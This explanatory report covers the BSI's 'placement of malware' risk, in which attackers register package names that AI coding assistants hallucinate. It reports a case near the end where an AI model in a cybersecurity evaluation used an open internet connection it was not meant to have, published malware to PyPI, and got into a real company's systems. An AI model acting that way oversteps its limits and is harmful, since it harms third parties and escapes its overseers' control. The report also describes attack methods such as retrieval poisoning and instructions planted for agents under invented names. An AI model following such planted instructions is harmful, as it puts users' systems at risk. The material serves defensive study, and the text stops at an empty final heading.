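# Malware placement with generative AI: the BSI misuse category "Platzierung von Malware"

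## What does the BSI mean by "placement of malware"?

Placement of malware (German: *Platzierung von Malware*) is a security risk of generative AI that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes in its guidance for companies and public authorities. An attacker puts malicious code where an AI programming assistant will recommend it, and a programmer who follows the recommendation installs the code. Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or giving a stranger control of a computer. People often use the term "placement of malware" more loosely for any AI-assisted delivery of malware, including phishing emails and fake download pages, but the BSI lists those under a different risk.

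### Packages, registries and invented names

Programmers write only part of the code in their programs. For the rest, such as code that reads a spreadsheet or draws a chart, they install packages, which are bundles of reusable code written by other people. Installing one usually takes a single short command. Most packages come from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for the programming language Python or npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can upload a package, and a name usually goes to whoever claims it first. Many package formats let the author include a script that runs during installation. If the installer blocks such scripts, the package's code still runs when the programmer's program loads it. In both cases, the code runs with the programmer's permissions and can read any files and access keys those permissions cover, so installing a package means trusting its author.

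An AI programming assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text, including program code. According to ANSSI (2024), France's national cybersecurity agency, developers use such assistants mainly to generate source code, but also to get to know new projects and to write tests and documentation. A programmer may ask the assistant which package solves a problem, or the assistant may generate code that loads a package the programmer did not ask about. A coding agent also runs commands, including the one that installs a package.

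A language model writes an answer by predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, based on probabilities it learned in training. Unless the model is connected to a package registry, this process doesn't check whether a package exists. Package names also follow common patterns, so the model can easily generate a plausible name that is hard to tell from a real one. Researchers call such invented content a hallucination, and a package hallucination is a reference to a package that does not exist.

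### The category and its example

The BSI report *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025) sorts 28 numbered risks into three groups: proper use, misuse and attacks. Placement of malware is R15, in the misuse group. The report also covers image and video generators, but it marks R15 as relevant only to language models. The entry consists of one paragraph and a worked example.

That paragraph describes two variants. In the first, attackers "strategically place their malicious code in existing public program libraries" so that a model will recommend the library to others. ("Library" is the BSI's usual word for a package.) In the second, attackers publish a new library under a name "frequently hallucinated by a specific LLM in certain contexts". The second variant is called slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for low-quality AI output. *How AI creates “slopsquatting” supply-chain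 risks*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, contrasts it with an older trick in which attackers register misspellings of well-known names.

The variants differ in whether the model has to make a mistake. With an existing package, it does not, because the package is real and recommending it may have been sound advice until the attacker compromised it. The model only sends more people to the package. The BSI does not explain how the attacker gains access and gives no example of this variant. Its wording is also loose. Elsewhere in the same entry, "public library" means the whole store, but the contrast with "entirely new libraries" in the next sentence suggests that it means a single package here. Slopsquatting requires the model to make the same mistake repeatedly. If the model invented a new package name every time, attackers would have no name worth registering.

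The BSI's example illustrates slopsquatting with a fictional package, "pakempf", and a fictional store, "SchadHub". (*Schaden* is German for harm, and "pakempf" looks like a contraction of *Paketempfehlung*, package recommendation.) It runs as follows:

1. An attacker reads forums for Python problems that many people have and nobody has solved, and asks a language model to name packages for them.
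2. The model outputs "pakempf".
3. The attacker recognises the name as a hallucination and publishes a malicious package under it on SchadHub.
4. A developer with the same problem asks the same model for existing packages.
5. The model names "pakempf" again, describes it as open-source code on SchadHub and supplies an installation command.
6. The developer runs the command and installs the malware.

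The attacker's initial choice of problem matters a lot. The BSI does not explain why, but we can infer that a common problem could yield many victims, and that if the problem is unsolved, the model has no real package to name.

The example makes the attack look harder than it is because the model's second answer includes the malicious package's full web address, including the account name. A model that finished training before the package existed and cannot search the web could hardly generate that address except by luck. On PyPI or npm, the attacker has to predict only the package's name, because the installation command fetches whatever package has that name.

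The example also has a person typing the command. R15 does not mention coding agents, but Kaspersky points out that an assistant may install the package by itself. In that case, nobody has to look at the name before installation.

### How the category entered the BSI's report

The first edition, BSI's *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (3 May 2023), has no such category. It covers three misuse scenarios: social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions), generating and running malware, and hoaxes. It also warns that language models invent content and that generated code can contain security holes, but it does not connect invented content with package names.

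Version 1.1 of the BSI's *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024), dated 27 March 2024, listed placement of malware as R17 and already included the "pakempf" example. The BSI cited an investigation by Lanyado, Keizman and Divinsky (2023) into ChatGPT's package recommendations. The English edition, *Generative AI Models* by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024), followed on 4 April.

Version 2.0, of 17 January 2025, added image and video generators and ordered the risks by when they arise in a model's life. This moved malware placement from R17 to R15 and gave R17 to training data poisoning, so "R17" is ambiguous without the edition. The BSI hardly changed the category's description, but it added a second reference, to a paper it had published with ANSSI in October 2024. *AI Coding Assistants* lists "package confusion attacks through package hallucination" among the new openings that assistants give attackers,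 along with indirect prompt injection and poisoning.

On its web page for *Generative AI Models* (2025), the BSI promises continuous updates and names audio generators as a possible extension. Version 2.0 still seems to be the reference text. *Risiken (generativer) KI*, a set of slides by Alef and Ibisch (2026) of the BSI's AI security unit, refers local authorities to the report and mentions no newer edition. The slides keep the three groups and list "Malware" under misuse without listing placement separately. Alef and Ibisch also warn that AI agents intensify existing risks, such as susceptibility to prompt injection.

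### What falls outside it

Several neighbouring risks also involve malware or a manipulated recommendation. The BSI separates them by what the attacker does.

| Risk in the 2025 edition | Number in 2024 | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| R11 Faking a (medial) identity | R13, "Social Engineering" | Impersonates someone, for example in a phishing email, and persuades the victim to install malware |
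| R14 Generation and improvement of malware | R16 | Uses a model to write or improve the malicious code |
| R16 RCE (remote code execution) attacks | R18 | Gets a model to generate harmful code, which an application then runs on its own system |
| R17 Training data poisoning | R26 | Manipulates the data from which a model learns |
| R28 Indirect prompt injections | R25 | Hides instructions in a web page, email or document that a model processes |

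The distinction from R11 matters most for the everyday use of the term. In a phishing campaign, the attacker uses AI to write text that goes to the victim, whereas in placement the victim uses the AI assistant and the attacker never has to send the victim anything. R14 is independent of both, since the malicious package in the "pakempf" example could be entirely handwritten.

The category is harder to distinguish from R17 and R28. Suppose an attacker wants models to recommend a malicious package that they would never otherwise name. The attacker could spread pages praising it and wait for them to enter the training data, or hide an instruction on a page that an assistant is likely to process. Either way, a programmer using the model would be in the same position as the developer in the BSI's example. The BSI illustrates indirect prompt injection with a similar case, in which the seller of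 a gaming app hides a sentence in a data sheet and a language model then recommends the app.

The most workable way to separate R15 from R17 and R28 is to ask whether the attacker alters the model's output. A slopsquatter only adds a package to the registry. The variant with existing packages is harder to classify because the BSI describes the attacker's aim (a recommendation) but not how the attacker achieves it. A campaign that used manipulated text to push a compromised package would count as R17 or R28 and, on the BSI's wording, also as R15.

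### Misuse or attack?

The BSI files R15 under misuse because the model still works in its original function. It therefore sees "an exploitation of the models themselves" rather than an attack on AI in the sense of IT security. This is right as far as it goes. Poisoning, as the BSI defines it, aims to make the model malfunction, and an evasion attack modifies the model's input. The attacker in the "pakempf" example does neither, and the model would have invented the same name without the attacker.

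"Misuse" is still an awkward label. The BSI uses it for people who get a model to generate outputs for harmful purposes, but the attacker only asks the model an ordinary question about Python. The harmful recommendation appears in the developer's session. The developer has no harmful intent, which makes this proper use by the BSI's definition, and the BSI also lists the underlying weakness, hallucination, under proper use, as R4. The 2024 German edition was slightly more accurate because it referred to the misuse of models "oder deren Eigenschaften" (or their properties), a phrase missing from the 2025 English edition. In their joint paper, ANSSI and the BSI simply call package confusion an attack.

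Placement would be more accurately described as an attack on the programmer, carried out through the package registry and exploiting the model's errors. If the attacker has compromised an existing package, the attack doesn't need those errors. It is then an ordinary attack on the software supply chain, with the assistant as an extra source of victims. Classifying placement as misuse affects the defences, because the BSI's countermeasures for misuse largely assume that the attacker is the person using the model.

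### The countermeasures

In the 2024 edition the BSI assigned four measures to placement: testing, careful choice of model and operator, restricted access and informing users. Alt and colleagues raise the number to ten, out of twenty in the report:

- **M1, selection of model and operator.** Buyers can ask, among other things, what a provider has done to reduce hallucinations.
- **M2, explainability.** Methods that show which sources an output rests on can help users to spot a faulty one.
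- **M6, M8 and M9**, which concern the model itself: the quality of the training data, further training on human ratings of its outputs, and robustness.
- **M11, comprehensive tests**, repeated when new weaknesses or attack methods come to light.
- **M13, validation of outputs**, for example by adding warnings or comparing an answer with trusted sources.
- **M14, retrieval-augmented generation**, in which a search component passes relevant documents to the model along with the question, and the user can see the passages behind the answer.
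- **M15, limited access to the model**, including limits on the number of prompts.
- **M16, informing users** about weaknesses and possible attacks.

These ten measures are for generative AI in general. None covers how a developer should vet a package before installing it, so the reader has to work out how to apply each one in practice.

The obvious way to apply M13 is to look up every recommended package in the registry. This catches an invented name only until an attacker publishes a package under it. After that, the developer needs other evidence, such as who published the package and how long ago. M15 looks weak here. A cap on prompts may slow an attacker who is collecting invented names in bulk, but a few ordinary questions will not stand out, and anyone who runs a freely available model on their own hardware faces no cap.

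In its cross-reference table of measures and risks, the BSI treats R15 differently from the rest of its group. R15 is the only one of the seven misuse risks to which the BSI assigns explainability, retrieval-augmented generation and user information, all of which help a well-meaning user. It is also the only one for which the BSI leaves out the filtering of malicious inputs (M12), which makes sense because the attacker's question looks like the developer's.

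The BSI did not carry this through in its table, which assigns neither M20 nor M17 to R15. Under M20, users check outputs against other sources before relying on them, and the BSI does assign it to hallucination (R4) and to insecure generated code (R6). M17 restricts the rights of an application built on a language model and can require the user's consent before a critical action. These look like the two most direct protections for a coding agent, because someone looks the package up and the agent cannot install it without permission. The omission is probably an oversight and no reason to skip either measure. M16 itself refers readers to M20, and the BSI cautions that its table is not exhaustive and that the assignments are not always clear-cut.

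## How often do AI models recommend packages that an attacker could supply?

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that in April 2026, five AI models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned when answering programming questions. It also reports that by November, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. These figures are averages, and an attacker cares more about the few names that models invent repeatedly.

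### Why models invent names, and why some recur

Models can get package names wrong because many Python packages have two names. Programmers install one image library as "Pillow" but load it in their code as "PIL". If a model puts the loading name into an installation command, the command may point to a package that doesn't exist or that belongs to someone else. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts spread such informal names, so models from different providers learn the same mistake. Models may also overextend a naming convention, for example by treating part of a package as a separate package.

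In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked several other explanations for the Python package names that models invent. About 8.7% of the names were real JavaScript packages, and only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had since deleted. Misspelling also explained little, because only 13.4% of the names were within one or two characters of a real one and nearly half differed by six or more. An attacker who wants these names therefore has to collect them from the models.

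Registering an invented package name is only worth an attacker's effort if models repeat the name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Restricting the models to their more probable words didn't reduce the inventions, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer. However, of the distinct package names that the 16 models generated, 81% were each generated by only one model, so an attacker would have needed to know which model the victims used.

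Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. One response included an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. A different model attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft. These tests don't measure how often models invent package names, because the user supplied them, but they suggest that asking a model about a doubtful package is a poor way to check it.

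### The first measurements

The BSI cites *Can you trust ChatGPT’s package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) for its "pakempf" example. Lanyado and two colleagues collected popular how-to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and put them to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 recommended at least one package that nobody had published in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and more than 80 of 227 questions about Python. Together, that is about 28% of the questions. Lanyado's later article, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, gives a similar figure of "almost 30%" but puts the number of questions at 457 instead of 428.

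The team also tested the attack by publishing a harmless package under one of the invented names. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, as an ordinary user would, it recommended their package. Once installed, the package sent the computer's name back to them. The test showed that the attack could work, but it covered only one name.

Spracklen and colleagues then measured the problem on a much larger scale. They note that a 2021 assessment of early code-writing models rated the risk of malicious package suggestions as low but did not consider invented names. Their study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected installation commands from the answers and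 asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the task.

The study by Spracklen and colleagues produced 2.23 million package mentions, of which 19.7% were missing from the PyPI and npm lists of January 2024. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models. These percentages are not comparable with Lanyado's, because Lanyado counted questions that drew at least one invented package, while Spracklen and colleagues counted package mentions.

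The attack got the name "slopsquatting" in April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt (2025) recounts in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word while the two were discussing registry logs. Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, and it caught on. These logs record failed attempts to install packages that don't exist. They could help a registry spot names at risk, but an attacker who obtained them would learn which names people really try to install, which can't be learned by questioning a model.

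### The 2026 replication

Churilov ran the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. Previous versions used outdated package lists and counted some correct loading names as invented. Fixing these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

For the new version, Churilov looked up each doubtful name in the live registries, using two separate methods per registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The models had answered in April but the lookups took place in November, so Churilov also compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the response. This distinguished packages that already existed when the model answered from names that the model had invented and someone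 had registered afterwards.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

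The best of these models does about as well as the best one from the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59%, so the lowest rate did not visibly improve over two years of development. However, DeepSeek, the only open model in the group, no longer does worse than the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response because it declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.5% of the prompts.

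All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all four providers. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker could not register every name, because four of the npm names lie in a namespace that belongs to an existing project and PyPI prohibits some names.

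The study has several limitations. Coding agents that can look packages up might avoid many of these errors, but the study did not test them. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

Other studies show that the rate depends heavily on the models, the tasks and the counting method. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Miscounting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found rates near zero on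 a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, after allowing for packages with two names. They regard slopsquatting as a rare event with serious consequences. That seems right for common tasks and strong models, but not for small models running on a developer's own computer.

### How many invented names does someone register?

The list of package names shared by all five models was meant to stay confidential, but it was mistakenly left in a public repository from 30 April to 7 November 2026. This mistake is part of the reason Churilov could study whether publication attracted attackers. If it did, attackers should have registered the published names more often than the others.

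The data do not show that invented names were more likely to gain a package if they had been published. In about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names gained one: 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. However, the groups were so small that the main comparison could only have detected a rise from about 1% to at least about 10.5%, so it would have missed a doubling or tripling.

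Little is known about the packages. npm removed one of the 25 because it contained malware. Another was an empty placeholder, which its publisher said was there to reserve the name. The package under the published name was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so a registration isn't proof of an attack.

If a model invents 4% of the package names it mentions and 1.1% of those are later registered, about one in every 2,300 mentions is an invented name that now leads to a registered package (4% × 1.1% = 0.044%).

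This average can mislead, mainly because it counts every name once, however often the models produce it. Churilov's totals imply that each of the 104 shared names came up about 26 times on average, and each of the rest fewer than two times. An attacker who picked a shared name would therefore reach about 15 times as many mentions. Nobody seems to have exploited this during the six months of the study, since the only shared name to gain a package got an empty one. The calculation also omits any name that an attacker had registered before the test, because such names counted as real packages. However, 0.4 registered packages does not mean 0.4 infections, because most of the packages may be harmless and not every mention leads to an installation.

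Churilov also found that at least 23 of the suggested names had once hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware, but the models still recommended the names. Churilov considers such names natural targets for slopsquatting. This is doubtful for the 13 npm names, because npm has replaced the packages with its own placeholders, and the security company Socket judged one such placeholder not exploitable when it reviewed an earlier version of the shared list. The PyPI names are targets only if PyPI lets anyone register them again, which Churilov does not report. It is also unclear why models suggest names that once hosted malware. Attackers may have chosen names that models tend to generate, or the models may have learned the names while the malicious packages were online.

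### Steering a model towards a malicious package

In the BSI's other variant, the recommended package is real but compromised, so a low rate of invented names does not limit the risk. More than 95% of the package mentions in Churilov's test were not invented, but some of those packages could be compromised. Spracklen and colleagues found that the models that invented the fewest names drew on a smaller set of packages, which may make popular packages more attractive targets.

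*ImportSnare* (2025) describes a way to steer assistants that search documents before they answer. The attacker uploads a malicious package and plants manipulated documentation where the assistant's search component will find it. In the experiments, the manipulated documents ranked above the clean ones. The attacker does not know what a programmer will ask or which assistant the programmer uses, so the documents have to work across different questions, search components and models.

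*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) uses the same route for a different purpose. The attacker plants working code examples that contain a security hole, with comments that falsely describe the code as safe, so that the assistant will copy the hole into the programmer's code. The attack involves no malicious package, so it is not placement in the BSI's sense, but an assistant that copies a planted security hole could presumably copy a planted package name too.

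These are laboratory attacks and give no rate comparable to Churilov's. They complicate the case for retrieval-augmented generation, which the BSI recommends as a countermeasure to malware placement. Retrieved documents can supply the model with real package names, but only if attackers cannot add or change documents in the collection. A company's reviewed documentation is much safer from such tampering than the open web.

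Nesbitt describes another possibility, in which a model recommends a package that is real but private. Many companies keep internal packages in their own registries. If a model has learned the name of one from leaked code, an attacker could register that name publicly, and a badly configured installer at the company might fetch the public package instead of the internal one. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used the same weakness, without AI, to get code into more than 35 companies. Nesbitt calls the version involving language models speculative and, as of December 2025, knew of no case.

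### Keeping invented names out of the answer

The most direct defence is to prevent the model from outputting package names that aren't on a list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that monitors the model's output as it is generated. When the model begins a Python installation command, the program checks each possible next piece of text against a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. It blocks any piece that could no longer lead to a listed name, and it lets the name end only when it is complete. The rest of the answer is unaffected.

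On five open models, this cut the share of invented packages from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and scores on a standard programming test stayed the same. The zero follows from the design, since the same list defines which names are allowed and which count as real. Liu and colleagues covered only installation commands in a chat, not coding agents or the files in which projects list the packages they need. The method requires control over how the model generates text, so users of a commercial assistant have to rely on the provider to apply it.

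Another approach is to retrain the model. In their original study, Spracklen and colleagues trained two models further on 560,000 samples from their main experiment, after filtering out the invented packages. One model's rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this loss with a technique called unlearning. They had the model answer programming questions and checked every package name against PyPI. Training then made the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the surrounding text close to the original. Once a question stopped producing invented names, the model reworded it and the process continued.

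The rate fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. Average programming scores rose slightly in the smaller model and fell by about four percentage points in the larger one. The test was fairly easy, however, because its 40 questions were variants of the 20 that the training had started from. Using PyPI to check whether packages exist is also risky, because if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training treats it as real and makes the model recommend it more often. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and advise using a package list audited for malicious entries.

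Giving the model a selection of real packages with the question is easier but less reliable. In the comparison of eight models, this retrieval step cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Liu and colleagues found much smaller reductions, and one model's rate rose slightly. Asking a model to check its own answer also gave mixed results. In the original study by Spracklen and colleagues, it reduced invented package names by 19% for one model but only 3% for another, which tended to label almost any name valid.

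### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

A registry lookup cannot catch an invented package name once an attacker has published a package under it, and PyPI and npm do not review first-time uploads. PackMonitor also fails if its list includes the attacker's package.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a detector for such packages. It first checks whether a name exists on PyPI. If it does, a second stage checks the package for signs that it is suspicious, mainly the number of maintainers and whether it links to its source code. They ran the detector on the output of two open models that developers can run on their own computers. It flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. In 90 of those cases the package was already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed them.

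Raj and Sahu describe these 90 as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, but they did not show that any of them was malicious, and one of the names may belong to a Mozilla project. Pillow's loading name alone accounts for 36 of the 90, and about a third of the prompts were deliberate traps. The "half" therefore supports only the point that models recommend wrong names that already exist, which a lookup cannot detect. It is not an estimate of how many AI recommendations lead to an attacker's package.

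Hillah and colleagues reached a similar result with different signals, including the package's age, the number of releases and whether the author had filled in a name. On questions about obscure or invented libraries, these signals produced ten warnings that a simple lookup did not, all about two packages. The researchers stress that both may be legitimate young projects. Their detector gave each only about a 30% probability of being a false or attacker-registered package, which justifies a manual check but hardly an automatic block.

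A new legitimate package can look much like a new malicious one. A company can avoid telling them apart by allowing only packages from a list it has reviewed. Spracklen and colleagues accept that such a list works better than a plain lookup, but they call it a blunt method that needs constant updating. Until someone updates the list, developers can't use new packages they may need.

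## Has malware reached programmers and coding agents this way?

Researchers have shown that coding agents install packages under invented or unclaimed names, even inside large companies. The evidence that criminals have exploited this is much weaker. No detailed public account of a suspected attack shows every step of the BSI's example, from the invented name to the installation on a model's advice.

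### Harmless packages under unclaimed names

After the first test with ChatGPT, Lanyado published a larger one in 2024. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under a name that models had invented, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. A research project at Alibaba told its users to install the package. The security company Aikido said Alibaba was lucky that Lanyado found the name before an attacker did. The download count doesn't show how many people followed an AI recommendation. The name was also the command that starts a real tool, so a person could have guessed it without a model.

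An invented name can also spread through copying, without models repeating it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the npm name "react-codeshift" to a batch of 47 AI-generated skills added to a public code repository in October 2025. Skills are text files that tell an AI agent how to do a task. At least two of these told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist at the time. Its name blends those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026. By then, 237 repositories contained the instruction, and nearly all of them were copies of the first.

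New packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on their first day from mirrors and security scanners, and then none if nobody wants them. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but npm's download counts do not show who downloaded a package.

The security researcher Alon Hertz got around this problem. Many companies publish a simplified version of their documentation for AI agents in files called llms.txt. Hertz collected more than 8,000 of these files from 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of these files, 120 named packages or web domains that nobody had registered, according to *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026). Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported each installation and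 the program that started it.

The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed from other large firms and startups. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account, gives the time to the first report as four minutes. The coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes carried out the installations. This is the best evidence that agents install unvetted packages in real companies, although Hertz has not named the companies.

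The names in the llms.txt files may not have come from a model. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed packages and copying mistakes as possible causes alongside hallucinated documentation. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes finding the same fault in ordinary documentation in July 2025. An agent that follows a faulty document does not have to invent a package name, so better models would not remove this risk.

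### Invented repositories and skills

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends slopsquatting from packages to code repositories and skills, and calls the attack HalluSquatting. The attacker also leaves instructions for AI agents under the invented name, which combines slopsquatting with indirect prompt injection. If the agent can run commands, the instructions can make it run the attacker's program.

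The repository tests used GitHub, where a project's address includes its owner's name. Users often ask an assistant to download a project without naming the owner, so the model has to fill in the name. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the download commands of ten popular projects created in 2025, and 92.4% of the answers contained a wrong address. For five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, only 0.9% of the answers did, probably because the models had seen those projects in training. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the address named an owner account that did not exist, so an attacker could have registered it.

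The researchers then registered one such account and tested six coding assistants 20 times each: Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline. The assistants downloaded the researchers' copy of the project in 35% to 100% of their 20 attempts. All six also ran the planted program, in 20% to 65% of their 20 attempts. The ranking of the assistants is uncertain because the test used only one project and few attempts.

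For skills, the researchers used ClawHub, a marketplace that serves the personal assistant OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave unregistered names for 127 of 140 requests (91%) for 14 existing skills. The researchers had chosen these skills because their names looked easy to confuse, so the rate does not apply to the whole marketplace. For ClawHub's second-most-downloaded skill, 38 of 40 attempts across four models produced the same unregistered name, and none produced the right one.

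In the full attack, the three assistants ran the planted program in 40% to 100% of attempts, depending on the assistant and the model. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest rate. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

Spira and colleagues published harmless copies of the originals and added the malicious parts only on their own machines. This protected other users but left the malware checks at GitHub and ClawHub untested. ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because its automated checks block malicious releases. The researchers cite other studies in which simple techniques got past such checks.

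### Suspected attacks

The largest suspected attack is PhantomRaven. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 npm packages published from August 2025 onwards, with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages looked harmless, but each required another package from an outside web address. npm fetched that package and ran its code during installation. The code collected email addresses and details of the computer and the company's build systems. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026.

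Koi Security infers the link to AI from the package names. Many are the names of real packages without their usual prefix, and the company argues that an AI assistant might suggest such short forms. It also asserts that victims installed the packages on AI recommendations, but it shows no model output containing the names. People also leave out prefixes by mistake. Misal and Raj call the campaign slopsquatting too, yet they describe some of the names as a bet that developers would do this. Other names imitate companies' private packages, which fits the weakness that Birsan exploited in 2021 without AI.

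It is also unclear whether PhantomRaven was criminal. Koi Security reported that its packages stole access tokens, but Misal and Raj, who found the data-collecting code almost identical in every wave, write that no credentials appear to have been taken. In March 2026 the packages' author told them that the aim was to show companies their weaknesses, possibly in return for bug bounties. By then the author had disabled the data collection. Misal and Raj object that the packages collected far more than a test needs, contained no mention of research and came from more than 50 disposable accounts.

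Another case came to light during Hertz's research. 三村 reports that documentation from the login service Clerk could lead agents to an npm package that a stranger had registered under the name of a command from one of Clerk's tools. The tool itself came in a package with a different name. Clerk has since changed the documentation to specify the right package.

OSV's July 2026 malware record, *MAL-2026-11069*, appears to describe the stranger's package. The package had no working function, but on installation it sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside address. The security company Mondoo lists it as a reconnaissance probe. Lanyado's first test package also sent back the computer's name, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whether a package came from a criminal or a researcher.

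The evidence of criminal intent is stronger for PromptMink, a campaign the security company ReversingLabs has followed since October 2025. An npm package disguised as a data validation tool stole any passwords and keys it found. In February 2026 it became a dependency of an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. ReversingLabs links the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and reports that the group's AI-written packages have tricked AI coding tools.

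The attackers behind PromptMink chose the package name themselves, so the attack did not depend on a model inventing one. The case is close to what the BSI means by placement if a coding tool selected the package, but if a person selected it, this was an ordinary supply chain attack on an AI agent.

Malicious skills have also appeared on ClawHub. Spira and colleagues cite another study that counted 824, but the count does not show whether users who installed them followed a model's recommendation or picked them from a list.

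### An AI model as the attacker

In one incident, malware under an unclaimed package name ran on other people's computers, but the attacker was an AI model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise for its model Claude Mythos 5. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Among a fictional company's files, Claude found setup instructions naming a PyPI package that did not exist. It opened a PyPI account and published malware under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it.

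The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into its systems.

No assistant recommended this package, so it was not placement in the BSI's sense. The incident still shows that an AI agent can carry out the attacker's part by itself, and that a newly published package can reach real machines within an hour.

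With one exception, the clearly malicious packages in the cases so far did not have names that a model is known to have invented, and the packages with such names were harmless. The exception is Churilov's npm package, which had a name invented by a model and was later removed by npm as malware. That does not show that anyone installed it on a model's advice.

| Case | Where the name came from | Malicious? | Installed by others? | Link to AI |
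|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado's package (2024) | A model | No | Yes | Shown for the name, inferred for the downloads |
| react-codeshift (2026) | A model, then copied skills | No | Probably, by agents | Shown for the name, inferred for the downloads |
| llms.txt packages (2026) | Company documentation | No | Yes, in company networks | Shown by installation logs |
| HalluSquatting (2026) | Models | Only on the researchers' machines | Not in the attack tests | Shown |
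| PhantomRaven (2025–26) | Mostly shortened or private names | Disputed | Probably | Inferred |
| Clerk-related package (2026) | A command in Clerk's tools | Listed as malware, purpose unclear | Unknown | Inferred |
| PromptMink (2025–26) | The attackers | Yes | Yes | Reported by ReversingLabs |
| Claude's package (2026) | A fictional document | Yes | Yes, on 15 systems | Shown, but AI was the attacker |

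### What changes when an agent installs the package

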